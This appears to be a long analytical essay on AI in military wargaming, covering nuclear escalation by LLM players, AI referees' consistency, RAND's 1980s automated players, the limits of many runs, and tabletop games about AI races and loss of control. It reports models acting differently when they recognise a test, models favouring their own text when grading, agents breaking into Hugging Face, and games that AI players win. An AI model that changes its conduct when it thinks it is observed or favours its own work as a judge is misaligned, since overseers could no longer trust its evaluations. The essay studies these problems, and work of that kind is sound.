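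Any simulation that a model recognises as a test has this problem, and wargames are easy to recognise because they have numbered turns and countries called Alpha and Beta. The way a question is presented can even determine whether a model answers at all. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refuse when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so it puts the choice inside a game about a fictional resource called "oranium".

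It is harder to say whether recognising a test would make a model more or less aggressive in a wargame. Chupilkin uses one sentence to tell the model both that it is being tested and what the examiners care about, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. A model that thinks it is in a contest of strategy might conclude that the examiners want it to win. Payne's models could therefore have been more warlike than they would be as advisers in a real crisis, or less. Chupilkin notes that the change in answers doesn't establish deception. Even without deception, a model's behaviour in a test can be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

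### Weighing the explanations

Of the possible explanations for escalation, the menu of actions is the easiest to doubt. Payne's ladder offered the models ten nuclear options every turn, but it also offered eight concessions, which they ignored. In League and Dawson's game, Red apparently used nuclear weapons without any menu. A menu may still raise the rate of nuclear use, because a model that writes its own moves has to come up with a nuclear strike before it can order one.

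There is better evidence that instructions affect escalation. Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that all five models they tested escalated, though they rarely used nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replayed that game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and added fewer than 50 words to its instructions. When asked to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, the model's average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and it took no nuclear actions. Giving it a short summary of research on how conflicts escalate cut the score by only 8 per cent.

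Lowering the model's temperature nearly halved the score with no change to the instructions, so part of what looks like aggression in a small model may be randomness. Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, with ten runs of each version, and conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But their result is also a reason for caution in wargaming, because if a few words can make Red less aggressive, whoever writes the instructions largely decides how dangerous Red is.

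Payne's transcripts contain a similar hint. In a game between two copies of Claude, one cited its role as aggressor and the scenario's remark that the opportunity might not come again, then concluded that it "must press my advantage decisively now". Payne also required the models to explain each action, which may have affected their choices. A model had to explain why acting below the level it expected from its opponent was the best strategy, or why the risk of matching or exceeding that level was acceptable. Nobody has rerun the games without this requirement.

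But models don't all escalate equally in the same kind of game. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. The two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn of a different scenario.

Panda and Reddie prefer the explanation that models learned from a literature full of threats and short of advice on backing down. This explains the eight unused concessions well, but it doesn't easily explain why behaviour differed between models or changed with a deadline. The three models were presumably trained on many of the same strategists' work, and GPT-5.2's training was the same whether or not a game had a deadline. The literature may teach models the moves without determining when they make them. Payne argues that the Cold War setting can't have dictated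 play, because the models behaved so differently in it. That is true, but the setting could still have pushed all three towards nuclear threats, to different degrees.

Training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the kind they prefer, explains restraint better than it explains escalation. Payne hypothesizes that this training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that the reluctance gave way when defeat looked certain. Panda and Reddie describe Payne as suggesting that the training makes models escalate, which is closer to the opposite. Elbaum and Panter report that GPT-4-Base, the only model in the 2024 study without such training, escalated the most, which offers some support for Payne's hypothesis. But that is one old model, and Payne accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can show what caused GPT-5.2's restraint.

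The results are best explained by several of these causes working together. Training may give each model a default level of restraint, which differs between developers and can be overridden by a goal or a deadline. This would explain why League and Dawson's players were peaceful until Red had an objective, and why a deadline changed GPT-5.2 but not Claude, which was already aggressive. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and evaluation awareness could also explain some of them. Giving a model a goal may lead it to treat a crisis as a task to complete instead of a test of its values.

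### An experiment that could tell them apart

League and Dawson's proposed test of goals and menus would settle their question with a few hundred runs. Separating all six explanations takes a larger experiment, but it would still need little compute if each run is a single decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* scripts nine rounds of a crisis in advance and lets the model decide only the tenth, so earlier choices can't cause differences in the final move.

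The model would play Red, slightly behind after nine rounds of a border crisis. Its instructions would either leave it to choose its own aims or tell it to settle the dispute on Red's terms. It would pick a move from a menu or write its own. The crisis would either continue indefinitely or end after this turn, when a ceasefire freezes the front line. The prompt would contain either no notice of a test or a notice that someone is testing the model's alignment with human values or its skill as a strategist. Combining these options gives 24 versions of the prompt.

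Training is harder to vary, and requires a model whose weights researchers can change. They would start with one that can follow instructions but has had no human-feedback training, and make two copies. They would train one copy on extra texts about threats and deterrence, and the other on an equal amount of text about restraint and ending wars. They would do half of each copy's runs before human-feedback training and half after it, which makes four models. This can't remove the influence of the original training data, but it would show whether adding more text of one kind changes the model's behavior.

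| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Training texts | More nuclear use after extra reading about threats, with or without a goal |
| Human feedback | Less nuclear use after this training; on Payne's account, a smaller effect when there is a deadline |
| Menu of actions | More nuclear use with the menu than with free-form moves |
| Stated objective | More nuclear use when Red has an assigned goal, with or without the menu |
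| Deadline | More nuclear use before the ceasefire, with the rest of the scenario unchanged |
| Evaluation awareness | Less nuclear use under the alignment notice, and perhaps more under the notice about skill |

Forty runs of each prompt on each of the four models come to 3,840 decisions, fewer than a third of the number Chupilkin collected. Comparing all the runs that assign a goal with all those that don't would measure the goal's average effect to within about three percentage points. People who don't know which version produced each free-form move should sort those moves, counting threats separately from weapons fired. The researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, because two models can differ by accident even when trained on the same texts. The notices would test only what a model does when someone tells it about a test, so a further set of runs could present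 the same crisis as ordinary staff paperwork to see whether the model behaves differently when nothing looks like a game.

Testing a single decision also misses anything that builds up during play. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three older models and scored the strikes they chose by expected civilian casualties. The average score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The prompt versions that most change a single move should therefore be tested in full games, where Red has to face an opponent's replies.

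## How much the referee decides

In a full game, Red's opponent chooses the replies, but the referee decides what those replies achieve. In *Adjudication* (2013), Stephen Downes-Martin argued that wargamers are wrong to treat referees as impartial controllers, because referees are "dominant players". When a player orders an attack on enemy ships, the referee rules on whether the ships sank, and both sides plan their next moves around that ruling.

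Downes-Martin was most concerned about new problems, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict, where nobody has much experience or data. A referee can look up trial results for tank gunnery but has no similar data on whether a cyberattack makes a cabinet back down, so the ruling on the cyberattack is an opinion that the players have to treat as fact.

### Two rolls in twenty

Suppose Blue tries to get a convoy of air-defence missiles into an island port before Red closes it, and the referee rolls a 20-sided die to settle doubtful actions. One referee gives the convoy a 60 per cent chance and requires a roll of 9 or more. Another gives it 50 per cent and requires 11 or more. Both judgements are reasonable, and they produce different results only if the die shows 9 or 10.

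Blue rolls a 10. Under the first referee, the missiles arrive. On the second turn, Red's commander sees that the island is defended and blockades it instead of landing as planned. On the third, Blue asks a neutral state to arrange talks.

Under the second referee, Red's patrols turn the convoy back. Red sees that the island is poorly defended and lands two battalions there on the second turn. On the third turn, Blue bombs the mainland ports that supply them. An analyst would report that the first game led to a negotiation and the second to strikes on Red's mainland, though the players were equally sensible in both.

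If the two referees differ by ten percentage points on every action, they will disagree on at least one of three rolls 27 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9³). Over twenty rolls, the figure is 88 per cent.

Some practitioners think the referee's influence matters less than it seems. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) records an online meeting hosted by the Naval War College. Pete Pellegrino, who leads refereeing for the college's games, said there that focusing on rulings instead of players' decisions means having "your eye on the wrong ball". On this view, a ruling only has to be plausible enough to keep the players making serious decisions. That standard is fair for a teaching game but harder to accept for an analytic one, because Red's decision to land was a response to a ruling. At the same meeting, Will Startin of the Navy Warfare Development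 Command described games that count the control team as a player and have a lead referee review its rulings.

The meeting also discussed a Cold War game in which the team playing the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons, which players in such games rarely did. The team had submitted a pre-emptive strike as a contingency order but never got the chance to confirm it. One participant thought this could explain the strike, since it is "much easier to draft a contingent order than to actually give the order". The players themselves said they couldn't think of anything else to do.

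### Epstein's experiment

In *Thumb on the scale*, Daniel Epstein (2026) measured how much rulings change when only the referee changes. Epstein founded the Long Game Project, a consultancy that could profit from wider use of these refereeing methods, and the experiment uses one of its exercises. The exercise covers the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and what investigators could prove about it. Seven roles, including the lab, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents, act over six turns. Their actions were scripted, so no player reacted to a ruling. Epstein ran the exercise under three standards of evidence, with three sets of dice rolls for each, which gave nine games of 42 actions, or 378 actions in all.

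Each action came with the player's own estimate of its odds of success and arguments for and against it. Under the exercise's rulebook, the estimate sets a target for the roll, so a player who claims 60 per cent needs a 9. Each argument in favour adds one to the roll and each argument against subtracts one, up to three either way, and the roll is then adjusted for resources.

Epstein kept every roll fixed and had AI referees rule on the same actions. In one method, a model started from the rulebook's numbers and could adjust them within limits if it gave a reason. In a second, the model ruled freely and set its own target for the roll. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each used both methods. In another method, four models from different developers ruled separately, and the median of their odds became the ruling.

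On one action, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook required at least 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini, ruling freely, required at least 12 and added nothing, so it failed.

| Referee | Successes out of 378 | Outcomes that differ from the rulebook's | Outcomes that change on a repeat run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook alone | 271 | – | 0% |
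| Opus 5, adjusting the rulebook | 258 | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, adjusting the rulebook | 279 | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Opus 5, ruling freely | 280 | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely | 251 | 11.6% | 13.5% |
| Panel of four models | 279 | 10.6% | No repeat run |

A model that ruled freely changed about one outcome in seven when it ruled on the same actions again. Starting from a rulebook cut that to between 3 and 6 per cent. Epstein expected some reduction, since a referee given a starting number should vary less. But the models weren't simply copying the rulebook. Opus kept the rulebook's target in only 16 per cent of rulings, compared with 93 per cent for Gemini, and was still more consistent.

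The choice of model mattered less. Replacing Opus with Gemini changed 7.7 per cent of outcomes when the models adjusted the rulebook and 17.5 per cent when they ruled freely. But variation between runs of the same model would account for about 4.4 and 14.7 per cent. The difference between the models therefore explains about three percentage points in each case, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that.

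### Forty changed outcomes and fifteen rulings

The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, more than one in ten, but produced only eight more successes because it turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Changes like these mostly cancel out when two referees are about equally generous on average but disagree about particular actions, so comparing only the totals would hide most of the disagreement. The average chance of success was 74.3 per cent under the rulebook and 75.4 per cent under the panel, a difference of about four successes over 378 actions.

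Changes can also go mostly in one direction. When Gemini ruled freely, it changed 44 outcomes, 32 from success to failure and 12 from failure to success, so the total number of successes fell by 20.

Epstein then checked whether the changes affected the exercise's four published findings, each of which depends on whether a certain event happens in a game. Two of the events happen when a resource passes a threshold, and many actions contribute to that resource. The other two happen when one particular action succeeds, so the finding about the next generation of agents depends on just 15 rulings.

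| Event | Rulings it depends on | Games in which it happened, rulebook | Range across ten AI runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actors adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 of 9 | 8 to 9 |
| The lab gives outside investigators access | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 to 3 |
| New agents resume their predecessors' work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 |
| Investigators name a weakness they share with the sceptics | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7 to 8 |

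Under the panel, the new agents resumed the work in all nine games. Epstein repeated four of the set-ups, and the count for this event changed in each, rising in one and falling in three. Epstein therefore advises analysts to count the rulings behind a conclusion before they argue about the quality of the referee. The advice is sensible and takes almost no effort to follow, but the finding that rests on 11 rulings changed less than the one that rests on 15. How close each ruling is to going the other way must matter too, and four findings are too few to show how much.

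Some of Epstein's expectations were wrong, including that wide disagreement within the panel would mark the rulings most likely to differ from the rulebook's. When the four models' odds were close together, 9.1 per cent of outcomes differed, and when they were far apart, 10.5 per cent did. The correlation between disagreement and a different outcome was 0.02, so the panel's disagreement was almost no help in predicting which rulings would differ.

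The panel's members could also answer that they were not sure, an option Epstein borrowed from human games, where many such votes indicate a divisive question. None did in 1,511 rulings. Epstein had also expected some refusals, after a model in a pilot twice declined to rule on an action that touched on biological risk, but there were none in 3,421 calls. A prediction that rulings would survive a player's objections remains untested, because the players were scripted and could not object.

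### Stable and correct are different things

The experiment measures how stable the rulings are but not whether they are correct, because nobody knows the right answers. The rulebook is perfectly stable, and so was the formula in Payne's tournament that gave territory to whichever side took the more extreme action. All the referees in Epstein's exercise, including the rulebook, gave actions better odds on average than the players had claimed (67 to 77 per cent, against 58.5). The referees may have been lenient, or the players' claims may have been too modest. Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI rulings, which would be the first check on those rulings.

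There is no figure for human consistency either, so the results don't show that AI referees are less consistent than people. A human umpire who ruled freely on the same 378 actions twice might also change one outcome in seven. The models also had less information about the game than a human umpire would. The repeat runs came six weeks after the first, so updates to the models may account for some of the changes.

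The fixed script leaves out the second and third turns of the convoy example, where players respond to a changed ruling. Epstein left them out because once two games diverge, nobody can tell which later differences come from the referee. The figures therefore cover only single rulings, and the effect on a whole game could be much larger.

### Remedies from human refereeing

Wargamers have several remedies for unreliable refereeing, though they rest mostly on experience and not on tests.

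The simplest remedy is to write down the reasons for each ruling. *Wargame Pathologies*, a 2004 report from CNA, a research centre that serves the US Navy, describes the "hand wave", in which events break a game's rules because the umpires have lost track of their assumptions. According to Epstein, the report recommends recording the main assumptions behind each assessment. Human referees often lack the time. In a typical Naval War College game with two moves a day, they have about two hours per move. One game, Global 14B, averaged 683 orders per move, so in two hours the whole team would have about ten seconds for each order.

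A model is fast enough to write a reason for every ruling. The log of rulings is useful even if the stated reasons are unreliable. Epstein could count the rulings behind each finding only because the exercise had kept them all.

A second remedy is to use several referees. In one matrix-game technique, everyone estimates the odds separately, all reveal their estimates at once, and the group uses the median, which limits the influence of an extreme opinion. Epstein's panel offers some support for this approach. Removing one of its four members moved the odds by about 4 percentage points on average, while replacing a single free-ruling model with another moved them by about 20. But removing one member of four is a much smaller change than replacing the only referee, and Epstein did not run the panel twice.

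A panel also has to combine the right numbers. On one action, its members set targets ranging from 11 to 17, but the models that set the lowest and highest targets both gave the action a 65 per cent chance, because the one that required an 11 added 3 to the roll and the one that required a 17 added 9.

Agreement within a panel can also mislead. In a medical benchmark that Epstein built, eight AI systems gave wrong answers to the same question, and an AI auditor agreed with them rather than with the official source.

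According to Epstein's summary, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) recommends rotating referees. This should keep one person's habits from shaping a whole game, but Epstein did not test whether it does. If AI models differ from each other by only about three points more than each differs from itself, rotating AI referees may achieve little.

Downes-Martin and colleagues proposed an independent board with the power to examine refereeing, outside monitors during play, and an external archive that logs every change to the data. They also listed ways to rig a game, such as putting a concept's advocates on the refereeing team or using a simulation that nobody can inspect. An AI referee would suit the last method well. They expected objections to the cost of their proposals, and answered that it should depend on how much the game matters to national security. The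 proposals come from experienced people, and the closest the historical cases come to testing them is the recount of missile hits in Millennium Challenge.

Giving AI referees a rulebook to start from is the remedy with the best evidence, but it will also make them repeat the rulebook's errors more consistently. It helps least with the new problems that worried Downes-Martin, who warned that methods that assume people already understand a situation "preclude the discovery of insights".

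Epstein also proposes that anyone who relies on an AI referee publish a short statement of how it ruled. The statement would include the method, the exact model, its settings and its instructions. Readers would also learn how often another referee disagreed, how much of the result depended on judgement instead of fixed rules, and what any human check found. The statement would also include the number of rulings behind each conclusion and the share of rulings that changed on a repeat run.

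Most of this is already in the records of a well-run game, though the repeat run requires making the rulings twice. Epstein's own statement gives no exact model versions or temperature settings and includes no human check. The Air Force's account of GE 26 does not even make the method clear.

### One model as player and referee

Epstein's players were scripts, so no model judged its own plan. In a fully automated game, one model may both play and referee, which software such as Snow Globe allows.

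Research that Epstein cites found that models favour their own text when grading, and that the bias is stronger in models better at recognising their own writing. If only Blue uses the same model as the referee, Blue may get better odds for equally good plans. If both sides use it, neither gains an advantage, but the bias could still favour the sort of plan the model would write over an unusual one from a human player.

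Matlin and colleagues had already warned about games in which AI systems both play and referee. When one model does both jobs, the referee shares the player's errors, so the log may contain no disagreement to alert a reviewer. Secrecy is also harder, because the referee has to read both sides' orders and the designer must keep that material out of the text the players receive.

Researchers could measure the favouritism with a simple test. They would have two models, A and B, write orders for the same situations, remove the names, and ask both models to set the odds of success for every order. Suppose A gives its own orders an average of 65 per cent and B's orders 57, while B gives A's orders 60 and its own 62. If the orders differed only in quality, both models should prefer the same set by about the same amount. In this example, A favours its own orders by 8 points and B favours its own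 by 2, an average of 5 points, or one face of a 20-sided die. The gap might arise because each model writes and judges orders using the same assumptions about tactics, rather than because it recognises its own writing, but it would distort the game either way.

Using a different model as referee would remove the direct favouritism, but not the errors that both models learned from similar texts. GenWar Sim avoids the problem for combat by using a physics-based model to calculate the results. Political questions, such as whether a blockade makes a government negotiate, still depend on somebody's judgement.

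## What thousands of runs can and cannot add

The main attraction of AI-driven wargames is scale. A staff can run a game between AI players a thousand times, change a single condition, such as the size of Red's navy, and run it a thousand times more. Over that many games, an AI referee's errors largely cancel out if it is too harsh on some convoys and too lenient on others. But if it underrates every convoy, more games only make the wrong answer look more certain.

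### Random error and bias

Suppose human players in a certain crisis would blockade a port half the time, and simulated players do so 70 per cent of the time. An analyst who doesn't know the human figure uses the simulation to estimate it.

Luck has a large effect on the result when there are only a few runs. The standard error measures the typical size of that effect and equals √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n) for n runs, which is 14.5 percentage points for ten runs and 1.45 for a thousand. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way. If ten runs happen to average 70 per cent, the interval goes from 42 to 98 and includes the true figure of 50. After a thousand runs, the interval is much narrower, from 67 to 73, and no longer includes the true figure.

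The general formula is:

mean squared error = bias² + variance ÷ number of runs

Each estimate misses the truth by a fixed amount, the bias, plus a random amount. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the average square of the random part, because the cross term averages to zero. More runs shrink the random part but not the bias. Here the bias is 0.20 and the variance of a single run is 0.21. Taking the square root of the average squared error converts it back into percentage points.

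| Runs | Random error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 20 | 24.7 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 20 | 20.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 20 | 20.1 |

From the sixth run onwards, the bias contributes more to the mean squared error than chance does. Seven games with representative human players would have a typical error of about 19 points, which is lower than this simulation could achieve with any number of runs. If the bias were only 2 points, chance would contribute more than bias until about 620 runs, and doing hundreds of runs would be well worthwhile. The analyst can calculate the random error from the runs, but measuring the bias requires outside evidence, such as human games.

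Comparing two versions of a simulation is safer than relying on a single figure, because a bias that is the same in both cancels out. Suppose a deadline raises the blockade rate from 50 to 65 per cent among people and from 70 to 85 per cent in the simulation. The simulated rates are both 20 points too high, so the difference between them is still the correct 15 points. A thousand runs of each version would measure that difference to within about 4 points.

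This works only if the model responds to the change as people do. In Payne's tournament, a deadline made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive but barely changed Claude, so at least one of them didn't respond as people would. More runs also don't help if two games differ in several ways at once, as Payne's game and the one by League and Dawson do.

### A thousand runs of one model

Runs of the same model are not independent evidence about people, because they all share that model's bias. Suppose different models' rates scatter around the human rate, typically missing it by 20 percentage points. A thousand runs of one model would be about as informative as one run from each of six models. Splitting the thousand runs among ten models would cut the typical error from 20 points to about 6.5.

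Mixing models removes only the errors they don't share. If ten models are all 10 points too aggressive because they learned from the same writing on deterrence, their average will also be 10 points too aggressive.

Repeated runs can also look more varied than they are, because a language model words its answer differently each time. In one game Red declares a maritime quarantine, in another it sets up an inspection zone, and in a third it closes the approaches to the port for safety reasons. A reader of twenty such orders may think Red has tried several strategies, when it has blockaded the port every time.

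Analysts should therefore sort moves by what they do before counting them. Suppose that of a thousand Red plans, 940 are blockades, 50 are bombardments and 10 are landings. Ecologists measure the diversity of species by squaring each species' share, adding the squares and dividing one by the total. The same calculation gives 1.13 for these plans, so the thousand runs have explored little more than one strategy.

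If a strategy never appears in a thousand runs, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that the model would choose it less than 0.3 per cent of the time. That estimate does not apply to a real Red government, where one inventive official might make the missing strategy the government's first choice.

### RAND's automated superpowers

The Pentagon tried to get the benefits of scale long before language models. In the late 1970s many of its analysts thought American studies of nuclear war were shallow, often little more than calculations of a missile duel. Human wargames covered more of such a war, but they were slow and explored one scenario at a time. The Defense Department asked for something better in 1979, and RAND began work the next April on a system that could replace the human teams with programs. Levin and Builder (1982), in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*, explain that the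 programmed players were meant to make the reasons for each action explicit and reproducible, so that people could dispute them.

*The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) describes the early design. A Red Agent stood for the Soviet Union and a Blue Agent for the United States. A Scenario Agent decided what other countries did, such as whether they granted bases or sent troops. A Force Agent tracked military forces worldwide and calculated the results of combat. A game lasted perhaps 10 to 30 superpower moves.

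The Red Agent began each move by comparing the state of the world with a library of situations that analysts had worked through in advance. It then followed the instructions attached to the closest match. These could require it to test its options first in a game within the game, using its own model of how Blue would respond. The designers allowed that model to be wrong so that Red could make realistic mistakes.

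Since nobody knew how Soviet leaders would behave in such a war, RAND planned several versions of them, called Ivans, and several American counterparts, called Sams. If the United States put its forces on worldwide alert, Ivan 1, a risk-taker with contempt for the Americans, might see this as the least a timid opponent would do and press ahead. Ivan 2 might become alarmed and change its plans.

*A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) explains how to build a model of a national leader. The analyst first wrote a short essay on the leader's world view, values and temperament, then filled in a checklist on matters such as willingness to use nuclear weapons. The analyst next drew rough decision trees for a few important situations, and finally wrote many if-then rules. Under one rule, an "Ivan", or model Soviet leader,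 treated NATO mobilisation as warning of a conventional war in Europe.

Random variation in the leaders' most critical decisions was still only a planned improvement in 1986. Analysts who ran the game many times therefore did so under different assumptions, rather than repeating it under the same ones. If they disliked a decision, they could find the rule behind it and change it with only modest programming skill, whereas a language model has no such rule to look up.

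The first experiments began with a simulated Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, spread to Europe and ended in intercontinental nuclear war. Davis and Winnefeld had too few runs to draw detailed conclusions. They recommended the system for exposing assumptions, checking plans for consistency and identifying risks. They advised against using it to predict events, to prove one strategy better than another, or to overawe senior officials, as they thought systems analysts had done in the early 1960s.

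Davis and Winnefeld also said they shared the sceptics' objections that the programs could be no better than their rules, that good analysis often means simplifying a problem, and that officials might be unable to absorb the results of so many scenarios. But they replied that sound strategy has to deal with these complications anyway, and that preparing the games had improved their own thinking. This is a good defence of the system as an aid to thought, but it gives no reason to trust what a particular Ivan does.

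Such a reason was hard to find because, as Davis, Bankes and Kahan acknowledged, there had been very few superpower crises and no superpower wars. RAND therefore had no real experts whose rules it could copy and no record to test them against. The team held small seminar games with experienced people and became convinced that the prototypes covered most of the issues that mattered to them, though it openly called this conclusion subjective. In *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation*, Davis (1988) still described a field without acknowledged experts or experimental data.

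Davis and Winnefeld also foresaw misuse. They feared a flood of self-serving analyses, and policymakers who saw only the few cases that matched their biases. More than forty years later, Matlin called something very similar "decision laundering."

The system, by then called the RAND Strategy Assessment System, did reach government users. *Adapting the RAND Strategy Assessment System to Force Assessment Studies* (Howe, Shlapak and Jones, 1991) reports that it proved valuable for many assessments by an office of the Pentagon's Joint Staff. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, and the war that would have tested the Ivans never happened. By 1998 RAND had another global wargaming system, which *JICM 3.0* (Fox and Jones, 1998) explains to new users.

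### The base of sand

Paul Davis, who directed the RAND programme, became one of the sharpest critics of military modelling in general. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) argue that the Defense Department was investing enthusiastically in faster computers and networked games but showed far too little interest in whether the underlying models described combat correctly. The paper grew out of a workshop of people who had built and used such models.

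Others had made similar complaints. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) says that John Stockfisch, writing for RAND in 1975, wanted a major shift of talent from building models to empirical work. In 1980 the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, called the scientific understanding of conventional war "relatively primitive".

Davis and Blumenthal give examples of the damage. Many theatre-level games underestimated the effect of surprise and fast manoeuvre, so officers learned that attacks fail without a large advantage in numbers. In 1989 NATO wanted to know the smallest force that could hold its front, whatever the size of the Soviet army. Analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and presenters did not mention the disagreement at first. In November 1990, when the United States was considering a ground attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts'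 models dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive.

Their most relevant example for the question of scale is the A-10, an aircraft built to attack ground forces. Some officers wanted it to be the first aircraft the Air Force retired, and others wanted it to be the last. Theatre simulations couldn't settle the argument because most or all of them left out known effects of air power, and their omissions were not all the same. Running each simulation a thousand times would have made its results more precise without adding the missing effects, so the disagreement would have remained.

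The paper also criticises organisations for often accepting a new model if it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. Similarly, one of the two purposes of the Joint Staff's project with RAND was to show that RAND's system could match the models and games the office already used. Such a match helps an office compare new studies with old ones, but it is no evidence that either model is right about war.

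Davis and Blumenthal wanted an office of military science that would sponsor historical research, compare models and publish the disagreements. They did not want it to certify models, because a model's suitability depends on the question. In their view, models should be tools for exploration instead of "answer machines".

Their paper collects examples from experienced insiders, so it doesn't show how common each fault was. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver later found in *Combat Modeling Issues* that debates about how to model combat had still not converged. Davis (2010) wrote in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S* that taking uncertainty seriously from the start still went against common practice in organisations.

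Language models don't remove the problem, because systems such as GenWar Sim still get their results from a conventional combat model. Davis and Blumenthal warned that serious errors become much more likely when people use models they didn't build and whose contents they don't know. An interface that lets anyone run a combat model by typing a sentence will create many more such users.

### Good uses of scale

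Even a biased simulation can reveal faults in a game or a plan, provided somebody checks what it finds. Chretien ran a supply wargame a thousand times to test its design. The first version measured supply routes in straight lines, even through mountains. The runs also exposed "ghost trucks" and stalemates that the rules had created by accident. Chretien fixed each fault, ran the campaigns again, and found the errors more valuable than the final win rates.

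Large numbers of runs are useful for finding rare failures for the same reason. If a plan fails in one run out of a hundred, ten runs have only a 10 per cent chance of showing it, while 300 have a 95 per cent chance. The simulated frequency may be far from the real one, but the staff can read the run, see why the plan failed and judge whether that could really happen.

Some wargames already involve repetition. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the UK's defence laboratory, describes games that replay part of a plan to examine the points where a human decision matters most. Procurement games compare a few types of equipment under tightly controlled conditions. Ideally, the players try the new equipment with the old doctrine, the old equipment with a new doctrine, and then both changes together. Otherwise a better way of fighting may make the new equipment look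 better than it is.

AI players could run all these versions cheaply, but the comparison is fair only if the simulation's errors affect each option equally. Davis and Blumenthal describe scoring methods in which light infantry divisions always do badly, though more detailed analysis that accounts for terrain can make them look highly cost-effective for certain missions. Repeating the comparison with those scoring methods would make the case against light infantry look stronger.

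Running many games can also show which conclusions hold when the models change. Suppose a staff tests a plan to supply an island, using three AI models as Red, two combat models and two estimates of Red's missile stocks. Running each of the twelve versions a hundred times gives 1,200 games. The plan succeeds in 51 per cent of the games, with an apparent standard error of 1.4 points. But the success rate ranges from 20 to 85 per cent across the versions, depending mostly on which AI model plays Red. The staff should report that range, because the 51 per cent depends on which models they happened to choose.

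In all twelve versions, the plan nearly always fails once the island's only fuel pier is out of action. The models could all be wrong about that too, but the staff can check by sending an engineer to inspect the pier.

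## Games about AI crises and the loss of control over AI

Games about AI crises mostly concern systems that nobody has built yet, such as AI agents that spread across the world's computers and can't be recalled. Their assumptions are therefore harder to check than those of a game about an island, where a staff with doubts can send an engineer to look at the fuel pier. Many of these games are meant for teaching, but their designers have also drawn conclusions from them about how a real race to build advanced AI, or a real loss of control over it, would go.

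### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began as free-form role-play and gained rules at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019. Two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Google and Baidu. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players can describe, and decides how to divide its AI research. The research follows a "technology tree", a chart the designers drew up in advance showing which discoveries and applications depend on which others. Teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have done, and a facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. The game also tracks each team's budget and its hard, soft and cyber power. Its designers call it a tabletop exercise, but it is closer to a wargame than most such exercises because teams compete and the facilitator rules on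 their moves.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw lessons from 43 games played over nearly 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Races between the teams repeatedly destabilised the game world. International agreements emerged repeatedly and then came under strain, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game. Players tended to form blocs along national lines, and supply chain disruptions slowed AI but did not stop it. The paper concludes that international cooperation is crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and offers its lessons as foresight for policymakers.

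The paper acknowledges several limits. The game was designed primarily for teaching, and one of its two purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The paper describes scenario methods as a way to prepare for futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely. It also lists cybersecurity among the recurring themes, but notes that the game is too broad to explore a cyber incident in detail.

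The lessons are also limited because they reflect three senior facilitators' views of 43 games, several of which they had refereed, rather than 43 independent results. An elicitation expert asked the facilitators a structured set of questions about what they had seen, and some of the paper's authors were reflecting on their own games.

Some of the lessons also came from the game's design rather than from play. The game starts from conditions that resemble a race, so it can't show that a race will happen, and the pace of AI progress depends partly on how the designers drew the technology tree. We learn more from the agreements, since players could propose anything and kept proposing those. But people who come to a game about catastrophic AI may favor treaties more than a real cabinet would.

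### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, runs a tabletop exercise about the approach of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It lets other groups run the exercise too. Players represent governments, AI companies, safety researchers and the AI systems. The person playing the AI draws its goals at random from a set that includes hostile, friendly and mixed goals.

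One player has described two sessions that had opposite outcomes. In the first, the American government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expect in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, which the AIs won easily, China had the worried and competent government, and everyone else behaved as the players thought they really would. China had much less leverage to push for a pause, because the United States had more computing power and international influence. China also had little to offer an American government that was ahead and unconcerned.

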